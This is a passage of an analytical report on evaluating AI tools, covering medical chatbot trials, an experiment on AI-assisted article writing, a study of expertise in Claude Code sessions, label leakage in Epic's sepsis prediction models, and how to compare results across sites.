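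Users then left about half of the remaining correct answers out of their own lists. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were right, so they picked out correct suggestions only slightly better than chance. Experts would presumably have recognised more of the correct suggestions.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed on the brain in similar terms, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second user had described a "terrible headache", according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues write in their summary that answers could change with the word "suddenly". A doctor would know to ask whether the symptoms had come on that way.

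The score of 94.9% therefore depended on doctors having written the descriptions, a domain-given condition that is easy to overlook. The models interpreted a complete case without having to get one from a worried patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what patients say and what a model needs the "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the history agreed with the final ones in 66 cases.

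*MedRoundsQA* (2026) provides similar evidence. It had doctors and models question the same simulated patient about 60 difficult cases. Junior hospital doctors diagnosed 48% correctly and the models averaged 27%, though the doctors asked fewer questions. But simulated patients may be a poor substitute for real ones. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model playing the patient, it named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and its scores on individual scenarios were unrelated to theirs.

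Bean and colleagues did not compare lay people with doctors who used the same chatbots, so they could not estimate how the chatbots' effect depends on medical expertise. The closest comparison is with another trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, in which 68 medical students worked on cases with or without a language model. Students with the model named the right diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. Their training may have helped them use the model, but the two trials also used different cases and tasks, so comparing them can't show how much the training mattered.

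The trial by Bean and colleagues has other limits. Its participants read about symptoms they did not feel. Real patients can report things that no scenario mentions, but they may also be frightened or in pain, so results could be better or worse in real life. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which an internet search may work unusually well. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so the models were old by the time the results came out.

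### Newer models, and tools that ask the questions

The newer studies described here address parts of the problem, but none repeats the experiment with current models and members of the public. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, respond to a report that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health chatbot, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6% of emergencies. That test made the chatbot choose from four options and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave 17 scenarios to five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, both in that format and as messages like those a patient might write. They blame the format for the failures, and their study is good evidence against relying on the original percentage. But no patients took part, so it can't show whether people would describe their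 symptoms well or follow the advice.

A tool can also supply some of the knowledge its users lack. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) involved 802 American adults who used the Google Health app. Some talked to an assistant designed to prepare people for a medical appointment, and others talked to a chatbot with the same underlying model but minimal instructions. Clinicians who did not know which tool was which judged 67.2% of the assistant's conversations to be comprehensive preparation, compared with 50.6% of the chatbot's. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those who used the assistant felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those who used the chatbot.

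Because both groups had the same model, the assistant's design accounts for the difference. The design is a system-given condition, which other clinics could install. But the study measured preparation, not diagnosis, and had no group without AI. Clinicians' and patients' ratings of the conversations were also not significantly correlated, so a tool that makes people feel ready may not prepare them well.

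Other developers have the AI take the whole history. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), 100 patients chatted with Google's AMIE system before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Patients liked it, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE got more useful information from them than an ordinary chatbot would have.

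### Planning and writing articles at IG Group

An experiment at IG Group, a British financial trading company, used the second design. Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025), in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, tested whether generative AI lets employees do the work of another occupation. They randomly gave some participants the company's own AI tools. Rand (2026), in *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, lists the participants as 12 web analysts (who regularly wrote articles for IG's website), 26 marketing specialists, and 40 technology specialists such as software developers and data scientists. Each participant planned an article and then wrote it.

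Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives these average scores for the plans, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| | Without AI | With AI | Effect of the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 0.30 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 1.14 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 1.03 |

The marketers and technologists, who did not normally write articles, gained much more from AI than the web analysts did. The interaction between expertise and AI use is −0.73 when web analysts are treated as the experts and technologists as the novices. Everyone who used AI reached about the same level, which suggests that the tool supplied most of what made a good plan. A company with no web analysts could expect decent plans from it, at least for similar articles.

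In writing, by contrast, the web analysts scored 3.96 with AI, the marketers 3.92 and the technologists 3.42. The technologists had scored 3.38 without it, so the tool hardly improved their articles. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap between occupations the "GenAI wall".

A gap that remains when every group has AI doesn't show that expertise changed the tool's effect, though. Showing that also requires the other groups' scores without AI. For writing, Harvard Business Review reports only that the web analysts did best without AI. The marketers almost caught up with them once both groups had it, so the tool probably helped the marketers more. It isn't clear from these figures whether it helped the web analysts write better articles at all.

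The explanations for the technologists' results also differ. Candelon and Bojinov (2026), in *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'*, say that technologists often made the AI's drafts worse by removing marketing language, cutting articles below the best length for search engines, and deleting calls to action, such as invitations to open an account. Harvard Business Review reports that many of them simply copied and pasted the AI's suggestions.

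Scoring an article written by the AI alone would help to settle this. If the unedited draft scored 3.9, the technologists were making good drafts worse, and the company could tell them to leave the text alone. If it scored 3.4, the marketers were improving mediocre drafts, and the company would need a marketer for every article. The experiment can't distinguish these cases because it included no articles written by the AI alone.

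The choice of outcome also matters. Rand reports that writing took an average of 22 minutes with AI and 87 without it. If the technologists saved a similar amount of time, the tool let them write articles of the same quality about four times as fast. A company that needs only passable articles might be very pleased with that result.

The experiment was small for estimating interactions. If half of the 12 web analysts had the tool, each of their averages comes from six people. If, for illustration, scores within each group had a standard deviation of 0.7, the 95% interval for the interaction between web analysts and technologists would extend about 0.9 points either side of the estimate, more than the 0.73 for planning. The true spread may have been smaller, but the experiment also covered only one company, one kind of article and a tool from 2024. Some technologists preferred short, plain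 articles, so they may have differed from the marketers in more than knowledge.

### Expertise in 400,000 coding sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) is much larger and more recent. It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's AI system for programming, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can specify exactly which accounting rules a Python script must follow and notice when it breaks one.

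Claude also judged whether each session succeeded. A session counted as a "verified success" only if the transcript also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, saved code changes that matched the task, or explicit confirmation from the user. Novices' sessions met this standard 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. Novices achieved at least partial success in 77% of sessions, and the other users in 91% to 92%. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, and the other users 5% to 7%.

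Occupation mattered much less. Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software-related jobs had verified success, compared with 29% of those by people in other jobs. Anthropic concludes that success with the tool depends more on understanding the problem than on knowing how to code, and that a working knowledge of the problem brings most of the benefit.

This is plausible, and it fits the marketers at IG, who knew what a good article looked like without having written one. But the study doesn't show that expertise caused the difference in success, let alone that it changed the tool's effect.

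One problem is that both ratings came from the same transcripts. Claude rated expertise partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. When a session is going badly, Claude may have more reason to correct the user, whatever the user knows. Suppose, as a made-up example, that expertise makes no difference and 250 of 1,000 sessions succeed. Claude corrects the user in 10% of the successful sessions and 20% of the others, and rates all of those users as novices. Novice sessions then include 25 successes and 150 failures, a success rate of 14%, compared with 27% for everyone else. These rates are close to the real ones, even though expertise has no effect in the example.

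The real rating system was less crude than this, because it also considered how precisely users gave directions and what they asked Claude to verify. But a user who asks Claude to run tests looks more expert and also produces the test results that count as verified success. Two equally good programs could get different scores because only one user asked for evidence. This can't fully explain why novices scored lower, because they also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require such evidence. However, the looser measure still relies on Claude's reading of the same conversation.

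Anthropic tried to allow for differences between tasks by comparing sessions that matched on type of work, subject, month, estimated value and whether the user worked in software. This rules out some simple explanations, such as experts doing more of the kinds of work that usually succeed. But it can't remove any bias in the expertise rating, and two tasks may still differ in difficulty even if a freelancer would charge a similar price for them.

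Anthropic inferred occupation from clues such as file names and the documents in a project, so the outcome of the session probably influenced that judgment less than the judgment of expertise. That makes the small gap between occupations somewhat more convincing than the large gap between levels of expertise. But the lawyers and managers who choose to use Claude Code may be unusually good with computers, or may attempt easier programs, so a law firm can't assume that all its lawyers would get the same results.

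Everyone in the study used the tool, so we couldn't tell how much it helped each group even with a perfect measure of expertise. Suppose novices would have succeeded 1% of the time without the tool and 15% with it, and experts 25% without it and 33% with it. The tool would then have added 14 percentage points for novices and 8 for experts. With different success rates without the tool, experts could have gained more than novices.

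Better data could answer some of these objections. Anthropic could rate expertise from a user's first message alone, before anyone knows how the session will go, or from a short test beforehand. It could judge success by whether the code was still in use a month later. To estimate how the tool's effect varies with expertise, researchers would have to give the tool to a random half of the users at each level of expertise.

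### Whether stronger models need less from their users

If a stronger model didn't need the user's knowledge, the system would supply a condition that the domain now supplies, and a success among experts would be easier to repeat among novices. The planning task at IG suggests that this can happen, as does Google's appointment assistant, which improved on a plain chatbot without using a better model.

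The medical trial shows why a more capable model may not be enough. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of its conversations, but fewer than 34.5% of users' answers included one, so at most about half of the users who received a useful suggestion included it in their answers. If a better model mentioned a relevant condition every time and users included it at the same rate, about 50% would name one, hardly more than the control group's estimated 47%. A better model might also make the choice easier by leaving out more of the wrong suggestions, but the trial can't show how much that would help.

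Some knowledge is also unavailable to any model unless somebody supplies it. Amin and colleagues treat the human and the AI as drawing on a common pool of information sources, some of which both can see. A stronger AI extracts more from the sources it has access to, but the share of its information that the human already has stays roughly the same, because that share depends on the field, not on the AI's ability. A doctor who notices that a patient looks exhausted still knows something that isn't in the records. A hospital could give the AI a camera, but that would change the tool's access to information, not just its intelligence.

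In their model, the effect of AI assistance depends on how much the user's information overlaps with the AI's. They assume that the user keeps counting shared evidence twice. When there is little overlap, a weak AI helps even this user. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the user worse off, and only a stronger one helps. When the overlap is very high, assistance is never the best choice, and the decision should pass directly from the person to the AI once the AI is good enough. With any overlap, an AI that keeps improving eventually does better alone than with a user who keeps making this mistake.

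This is a mathematical result about a simplified user and rests on strong assumptions, but it shows that "users need less knowledge" can mean two things. The AI may have become good enough for novices to get what experts get, or so good that input from either group only makes its results worse. In the second case, a buyer who adds expert reviewers may be paying for worse results. The dominance trap that Campagner and colleagues describe is a milder version, in which the reviewers are still there but have stopped catching mistakes.

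Anthropic suggests that if expertise came to matter less over time, models would seem to be supplying the judgement that users now bring. Over the seven months of its study, success rates rose for people in software jobs and in other jobs, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same. Models may still have taken over some of the users' work. The estimated value of an average task rose by 27% over the same period, so people may have used the better models to attempt harder things. A novice in April could have been getting more help than a novice in October and still have failed as often.

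A fair test would therefore keep the tasks fixed. Researchers could give an old model, a new model or no AI at random to both novices and experts, and compare the interaction under the two models:

change in interaction = (experts' gain − novices' gain) with the new model − (experts' gain − novices' gain) with the old model

A negative result would show that the new model had reduced the advantage of being an expert. Researchers comparing only the two models could omit the group without AI, since it cancels out, but they would not know whether either model helped anybody. As with any interaction, measuring the change in the experts' advantage as precisely as the average difference between the two models takes about four times as many people. Having each person do many tasks would reduce that number, but people also learn as they go. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over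 Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) treats this repeated use as a separate design problem.

The results would be easier to interpret if the researchers also ran both models alone, once on experts' requests and once on novices' own words. The difference between the two scores would show how much each model still depends on a good description of the problem. Researchers could do this now with the opening messages from the 2024 medical trial, without recruiting anyone. They would still need live participants to find out whether people recognise the right answer.

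## Checking whether a predictive model repeats what experts already know

An expert can contribute to an AI tool's success without using it. When a doctor suspects a serious infection and orders a blood test, the order goes into the patient's electronic record. A model that reads the record can "predict" the infection from that order. The experiments in the previous section, which varied who used a tool, would not detect this contribution because it reaches the model through the data. The contribution is still a domain-given condition, because the model's accuracy depends on doctors at that hospital noticing who is ill.

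Researchers call this label leakage, because the input contains hints of the answer. Much of the evidence concerns sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and contributes to about a third of hospital deaths in the United States. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so a useful warning has to come before the doctor recognizes the sepsis.

### How a doctor's suspicion gets into the record

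Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. They compared how well the result of a laboratory test and the time when doctors ordered it predicted whether a patient would be alive three years later. For 118 of 174 tests, the timing predicted survival better than the result did.

Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless a patient worries them, so the time of a test can help predict survival. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Survival was higher among patients tested at 4 pm, even when their count was abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%). Most of the patients tested at 4 am were already in the hospital, but that explained only part of the difference.

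In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) left out test results altogether and used billing records from 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. A bill shows that somebody ordered a test for heart damage, but not what the test found. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Using the first day's charges and facts known at admission, such as age, their models reached 0.89 for death in hospital. A leading published model that used full medical records had reached 0.95.

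Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that models with similar scores may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders. The comparison is rough because the two models covered different hospitals. One model also ranks 11% of pairs wrongly and the other 5%, so the gap is larger than it looks. Much of the accuracy came from age and other admission details, not from doctors' decisions. The billing models are most useful as a benchmark. A vendor whose product scores 0.89 for deaths in hospital has not yet shown that the product uses any information beyond what the staff did.

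Whether this matters depends on the model's purpose. A manager forecasting how many beds the hospital will need can use a model that relies on doctors' suspicions, but an alert from that model may give the doctor who ordered the test no new information.

### The time-cut test

An evaluator who has the model's past predictions and the times of doctors' orders can check for leakage:

1. Choose the actions that show that an expert already suspects the problem. For sepsis, these could be orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria) or lactate (a sign that organs are short of oxygen).
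2. Find when the first of these actions happened for each patient.
3. Measure the model's accuracy on all predictions up to the usual endpoint, such as the moment when the patient meets the official criteria for sepsis.
4. Measure it again on only the predictions made before the first action.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with a simple comparison model that gets no data on experts' actions, and subtract its drop.

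In symbols, if *M* is the AUROC of the model under test and *C* that of the comparison model,

extra drop = (*M* up to endpoint − *M* before first action) − (*C* up to endpoint − *C* before first action)

The last step is necessary because an earlier cut-off removes hours of measurements along with signs of the doctor's suspicion, including measurements from when the patient was most obviously getting worse. That would make the task harder for any model, and the comparison model shows roughly how much harder.

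### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, sells a sepsis model with its software. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) ran the time-cut test on the model's first version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and the hospital treated a score of six or more as an alert. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of the hospitalizations. In 84.8% of the hospitalizations with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of the four kinds of order before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

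| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, and precision is the share of flagged patients who had sepsis. The figures for the whole stay include scores from after the patient developed sepsis, so they don't measure how well the model warns of sepsis early. The 5% precision in the last row is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random.

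The model's performance depended on which order was used as the cutoff. The AUROC was 0.53 when Kamran and colleagues cut the data at the first blood culture, but 0.61, hardly lower than before, when they cut it at the first order for fluids. Doctors tend to order blood cultures when they strongly suspect an infection. Fluid orders were less common and usually came at about the time the patient met the criteria, so cutting there removed little data.

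A drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the sepsis model was copying doctors. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic details and past visits, without any of the doctors' orders, and its accuracy fell too. University of Michigan's news release, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, suggests that the sepsis model "may be cribbing doctors' suspicions", and Becker's Hospital Review covered the study in similar terms, but neither mentions the comparison model.

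| | Before the sepsis criteria were met | Before any sign of treatment | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The Epic model's drop of 0.15 is therefore 0.06 larger than the drop in a model that had no orders to copy. Scarcer data probably explain part of the other 0.09. A typical patient with sepsis had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of treatment, and 79 by the time they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues sorted these patients into five groups by how much data they had. The Epic model did worse before treatment in every group, but the gap was smaller in groups with more data.

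Even the extra drop of 0.06 is hard to interpret. It may overstate the copying, because a test order also produces a laboratory result, which the Epic model could use and the comparison model could not. Some of the extra drop may therefore come from losing real information about the patient's blood. It may also understate the copying, because the comparison model used nurses' scores, and nurses check patients more closely when they are worried about them. The comparison model also started at 0.60, so it could fall only 0.10 before it was no better than guessing.

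### A problem with taking the highest score

Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score the model produced during the period in question, so a stay with more scores had more chances of a high one. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that this common method distorts the AUROC when patients with and without the disease are followed for different lengths of time.

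As an extreme example of the distortion, suppose a worthless model gave every patient a new random number every 20 minutes. At Michigan, the median stay was 268 hours for patients with sepsis and 86 hours for the others, so a typical patient would get about 804 numbers with sepsis and 258 without. If we compared one such patient from each group, the patient with sepsis would have the highest number 804 / (804 + 258) = 76% of the time, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. If we counted only the numbers from before patients met the sepsis criteria, typically five hours after admission, the patient with sepsis would have 15 numbers against 258, and the AUROC would fall to about 0.05.

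Real scores change slowly, so the true distortion is far smaller. But it would inflate the figure for the whole stay and lower the figures for earlier periods, which may help explain how a model could do slightly worse than guessing. The comparison model covered the same periods, so comparing the two models' drops also removes some of the distortion.

The study shows that the model gave Michigan's doctors no useful early ranking of their patients. Whatever the cause, that would be enough for a similar hospital to turn the product down. The model plausibly relied in part on doctors' suspicions, and the results for blood cultures support this, but the study does not show that this reliance caused most of the drop.

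### Patients whom doctors were already treating

Another Michigan study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), addressed the question more directly. It examined 38,455 hospitalizations and found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, only 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors were already treating the rest, nearly four in five, promptly.

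Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the difference to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated onset to when a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic had in essence built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients. So leakage can come from the choice of outcome as well as from the inputs, and removing doctors' orders from the inputs would not fix leakage from the outcome.

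The alert threshold affects timing too. In research reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the Epic score reached the higher, more accurate thresholds of 8 to 10. Epic replied in Becker's Hospital Review that most of its customers use lower thresholds, which give earlier alerts but also more false alarms.

### The second version

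Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, each of which had trained it locally. They then changed the endpoint to the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

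| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria were met | AUROC before clinicians' first order |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The drops are tiny. In the cases the new model caught, its warning came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first order, depending on the health system. The original model scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients, so the improvement isn't just due to easier cases. These results are good evidence that the new version relies much less on these orders.

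The high AUROCs need careful interpretation, though, because this study, unlike the 2024 one, included emergency patients who went home after a few hours, and they are easy to rank below seriously ill patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The study ran the new version at Mass General Brigham, a health system in New England, without showing doctors the scores. The AUROC was 0.89 over 198,494 visits, but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. Part of the overall figure therefore reflects a distinction between sicker and healthier patients that doctors already make when they decide whom to admit.

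Dutta and colleagues also ran the time-cut test and concluded that accuracy was not significantly lower before doctors recognised sepsis. But when they cut the data at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They do not address this drop in their discussion. It could be a sign of leakage, but it may instead reflect a change in which patients were left in the analysis. A second measure of accuracy, which rises when sepsis is more common among the patients analysed, went up from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests that the cut removed many healthy patients and left a sicker group, which is harder to rank. An evaluator who runs this test should report how many patients with and without the disease remain after each cut.

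The time-cut test also can't correct errors in how the outcome is recorded. Both studies used the Sepsis-3 definition, which hospital computers apply by checking for organ damage together with a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspected or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient counts as not having had it. A model that flagged these patients would give doctors new information, but the evaluation would count the flags as false alarms. To find such cases, doctors would have to review the records of patients who were never treated for sepsis.

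In the four-system study, clinicians also saw the alerts. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that then make the alert count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues recognised this risk but found that sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch to the new version. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores.

Tuttle and colleagues found a wider gap when they changed the unit of analysis. They tested the new version, without local training, at three hospitals in the Boston area. It had an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score. When they checked hour by hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC averaged 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly figure is closer to doctors' experience because they receive alerts hour by hour, although local training might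 have improved it.

### Whether the alerts help patients anyway

In response to the 2024 study, an Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows. The spokesperson said they had reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and that patients had received antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner without an increase in overall antibiotic use.

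The reply is reasonable, because AUROC does not measure the tool's effect. An alert that gives a doctor no new information can still remind them to follow up a suspicion, or bring a pharmacist who gets the antibiotic to the bedside. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* (2021) reports that patients whose doctors received alerts got antibiotics faster and spent fewer days in hospital. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and others that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. If the benefit depends on the workflow, a hospital may not get it by buying only the model.

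The 44% is weaker evidence because, as Dutta and colleagues point out, it comes from a comparison before and after the alert's introduction and relied on billing codes. A campaign against sepsis makes staff look harder for it, so they record milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 recorded patients die. If staff start recording another 60 mild cases and all of those patients survive, the odds of death fall by 43% even though no lives were saved.

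A more recent evaluation counted deaths among all inpatients, which avoids that problem. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared 14,254 hospital stays with 86,884 earlier ones, from before one health system made the scores visible to clinicians. Patients died in 1.21% of the later stays, against 1.82% expected from the earlier records. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

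That improvement may be too large to credit to the alerts. Deaths fell by a third, and sepsis contributes to about a third of hospital deaths nationally. If this health system was typical, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every death involving sepsis. Something else probably changed as well, such as the mix of patients or other care. The later period covered only four months and included fewer patients with sepsis. Only random assignment could separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of such changes.

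### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Besides staff decisions, a model can use the hospital the data came from as a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of images from the two hospitals. One clue was the small label that marks the left or right side of the patient.

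The hospital alone was a strong predictor of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without using anything in the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

The network trained to find pneumonia at both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the two combined, but only 0.805 and 0.733 on each hospital's images separately. At a third hospital system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. The combined score was higher than any of these because telling the hospitals apart improved the network's score on the combined images.

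Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by building training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at the two hospitals or ten times as common at one of them. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on images from those two hospitals. Training with unequal rates improved its performance at the two hospitals but not in Indiana. Because only the rates differed between the training sets, this is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the drop in the sepsis study. A buyer can guard against such shortcuts by asking a vendor for the AUROC within each hospital as well as the AUROC for all of them together.

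### Why ordering habits matter at a new hospital

A hospital's ordering habits can mislead a model in a similar way. For example, a model might flag every patient with a lactate order at three hospitals, each with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis. At the first, doctors order lactate when they suspect sepsis. At the second, they order it for anyone with a fever. At the third, the doctors are overstretched and rarely think of sepsis in time.

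| How staff order lactate | Patients with sepsis flagged | Other patients flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| On suspicion | 40 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 30% |
| For every fever | 45 of 50 | 475 of 950 | 9% |
| Rarely | 10 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 50% |

At the second hospital, doctors would get so many false alarms that they might ignore them all. The third hospital has the highest precision, but the model misses 40 of its 50 patients with sepsis. This hospital most needs warnings but gets the least help, because the model depends on staff suspecting sepsis and the staff there don't suspect it.

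Real models use many inputs, so they would fail less dramatically, but the meaning of an order still varies. At Michigan, 38% of lactate orders came from order sets, which are ready-made bundles that a doctor requests together. Where lactate is part of a common bundle, you can infer less from an order for it about what the doctor thinks. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also found that a model trained only on heart attack patients predicted their outcomes better than one trained on all patients. They suggest that the same action can mean different things in different contexts.

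The evidence that ordering habits explain why sepsis models perform differently between hospitals is still indirect. Differences between patients may also matter. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the first version of the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses. A hospital with different ordering habits will usually have different patients, so a lower AUROC there doesn't show whether the habits or the patients are responsible.

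Some of the model's dependence on staff is written into Epic's guidance, which advises hospitals to disregard the new version's scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet. This excluded 9.8% of the patients with sepsis at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. How soon the model can help therefore depends on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory returns the result.

Training the model on local records can solve the second hospital's problem, because the model can learn that a lactate order there means little. The third hospital's problem would remain, because if nobody suspected sepsis, the records contain no suspicion for the model to learn from. With a definition like Sepsis-3, many of the missed patients would not count as cases. That hospital needs a model that uses measurements its staff take for every patient, such as pulse, temperature and blood pressure.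 The simple comparison model at Michigan relied largely on such measurements, and its predictions before treatment began were barely better than guessing.

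## Comparing results across sites and allowing for who took part

The updated Epic sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.82 at one health system and 0.92 at another. A study at a single site could not have revealed that difference, however many patients it had. A buyer at a new site needs to know how much a tool's performance varies from place to place, as well as its average. The buyer also needs to know how the study sites and the people in them came to take part, because volunteers often differ from the people who get the tool later.

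### The average effect and the effect at the next site

Suppose five offices each run a randomized trial of the same AI tool. They estimate that it changes the share of cases they resolve by 12, 9, 2, −1 and 8 percentage points, an average gain of 6. Each estimate has a standard error of 2 points, so chance alone would typically put it about that far from the office's true effect.

If the true effect were the same everywhere, the five estimates would have a variance of about 2² = 4. Their variance is 28.5. The remaining 24.5 is an estimate of the *between-site variance* (τ²), which measures how much the true effects differ. Its square root, τ, is about 5 points, the typical distance between one office's true effect and the average.

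The *confidence interval* is a plausible range for the average effect across offices like these. The *prediction interval* is a plausible range for the true effect at one new office. For a 95% interval of each kind,

confidence interval = average ± *t* × SE

prediction interval = average ± *t* × √(τ² + SE²)

SE is the standard error of the average, here √(28.5 / 5) = 2.4. The multiplier *t* depends on the number of sites, *k*, and is 2.78 with *k* − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. The confidence interval runs from −0.6 to 12.6, and the prediction interval from about −9 to 21.

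The manager of a sixth office needs the prediction interval. On the same assumptions, the tool has about a one in six chance of making things worse there, even though it helped at four of the five offices. An analyst who ignored the between-site variance would treat the five trials as measurements of one number and report a narrow interval of 4.2 to 7.8, which contains none of the five offices' results.

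Larger trials at the same offices would hardly narrow the prediction interval. Even if each office tested so many cases that its standard error was almost zero, the interval would still run from about −9 to 21. Adding offices would narrow it more, but only up to a point. With 50 offices and the same spread, the confidence interval for the average would shrink to between 4.5 and 7.5, but the prediction interval would still run from −4 to 16 because the tool's effect really does differ between offices.

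The prediction interval is rough. Five offices are too few to estimate τ well, and it could plausibly be anything from 2.5 to 15 points. Some statisticians use *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, which widens the interval to about −11 to 23. The formula also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve and that the new office is a random draw from the same population as the others. The second is often the weakest assumption.

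### Why a few sites can't show what made the difference

With only five offices, the three best will nearly always share something that the other two lack, so finding a shared feature doesn't show that it caused their better results. If those three had experienced staff and the other two had trainees, for example, they may also have had newer computers, more enthusiastic managers or simpler cases.

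If each of the five offices has a 50% chance of having a yes-or-no feature unrelated to the results, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the feature will perfectly separate the three best offices from the two worst. If an evaluator checks 20 such features, there is about a 72% chance that at least one will do so. The implementation checklists described earlier include several dozen factors. A regression doesn't solve the problem, because an intercept and four features can normally fit any five results exactly.

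When a feature such as staff experience varies within each office, an evaluator can get better evidence by comparing experienced staff with trainees in the same office, because they share the same computers and manager. If a feature applies to a whole site, researchers can choose at random which sites get it.

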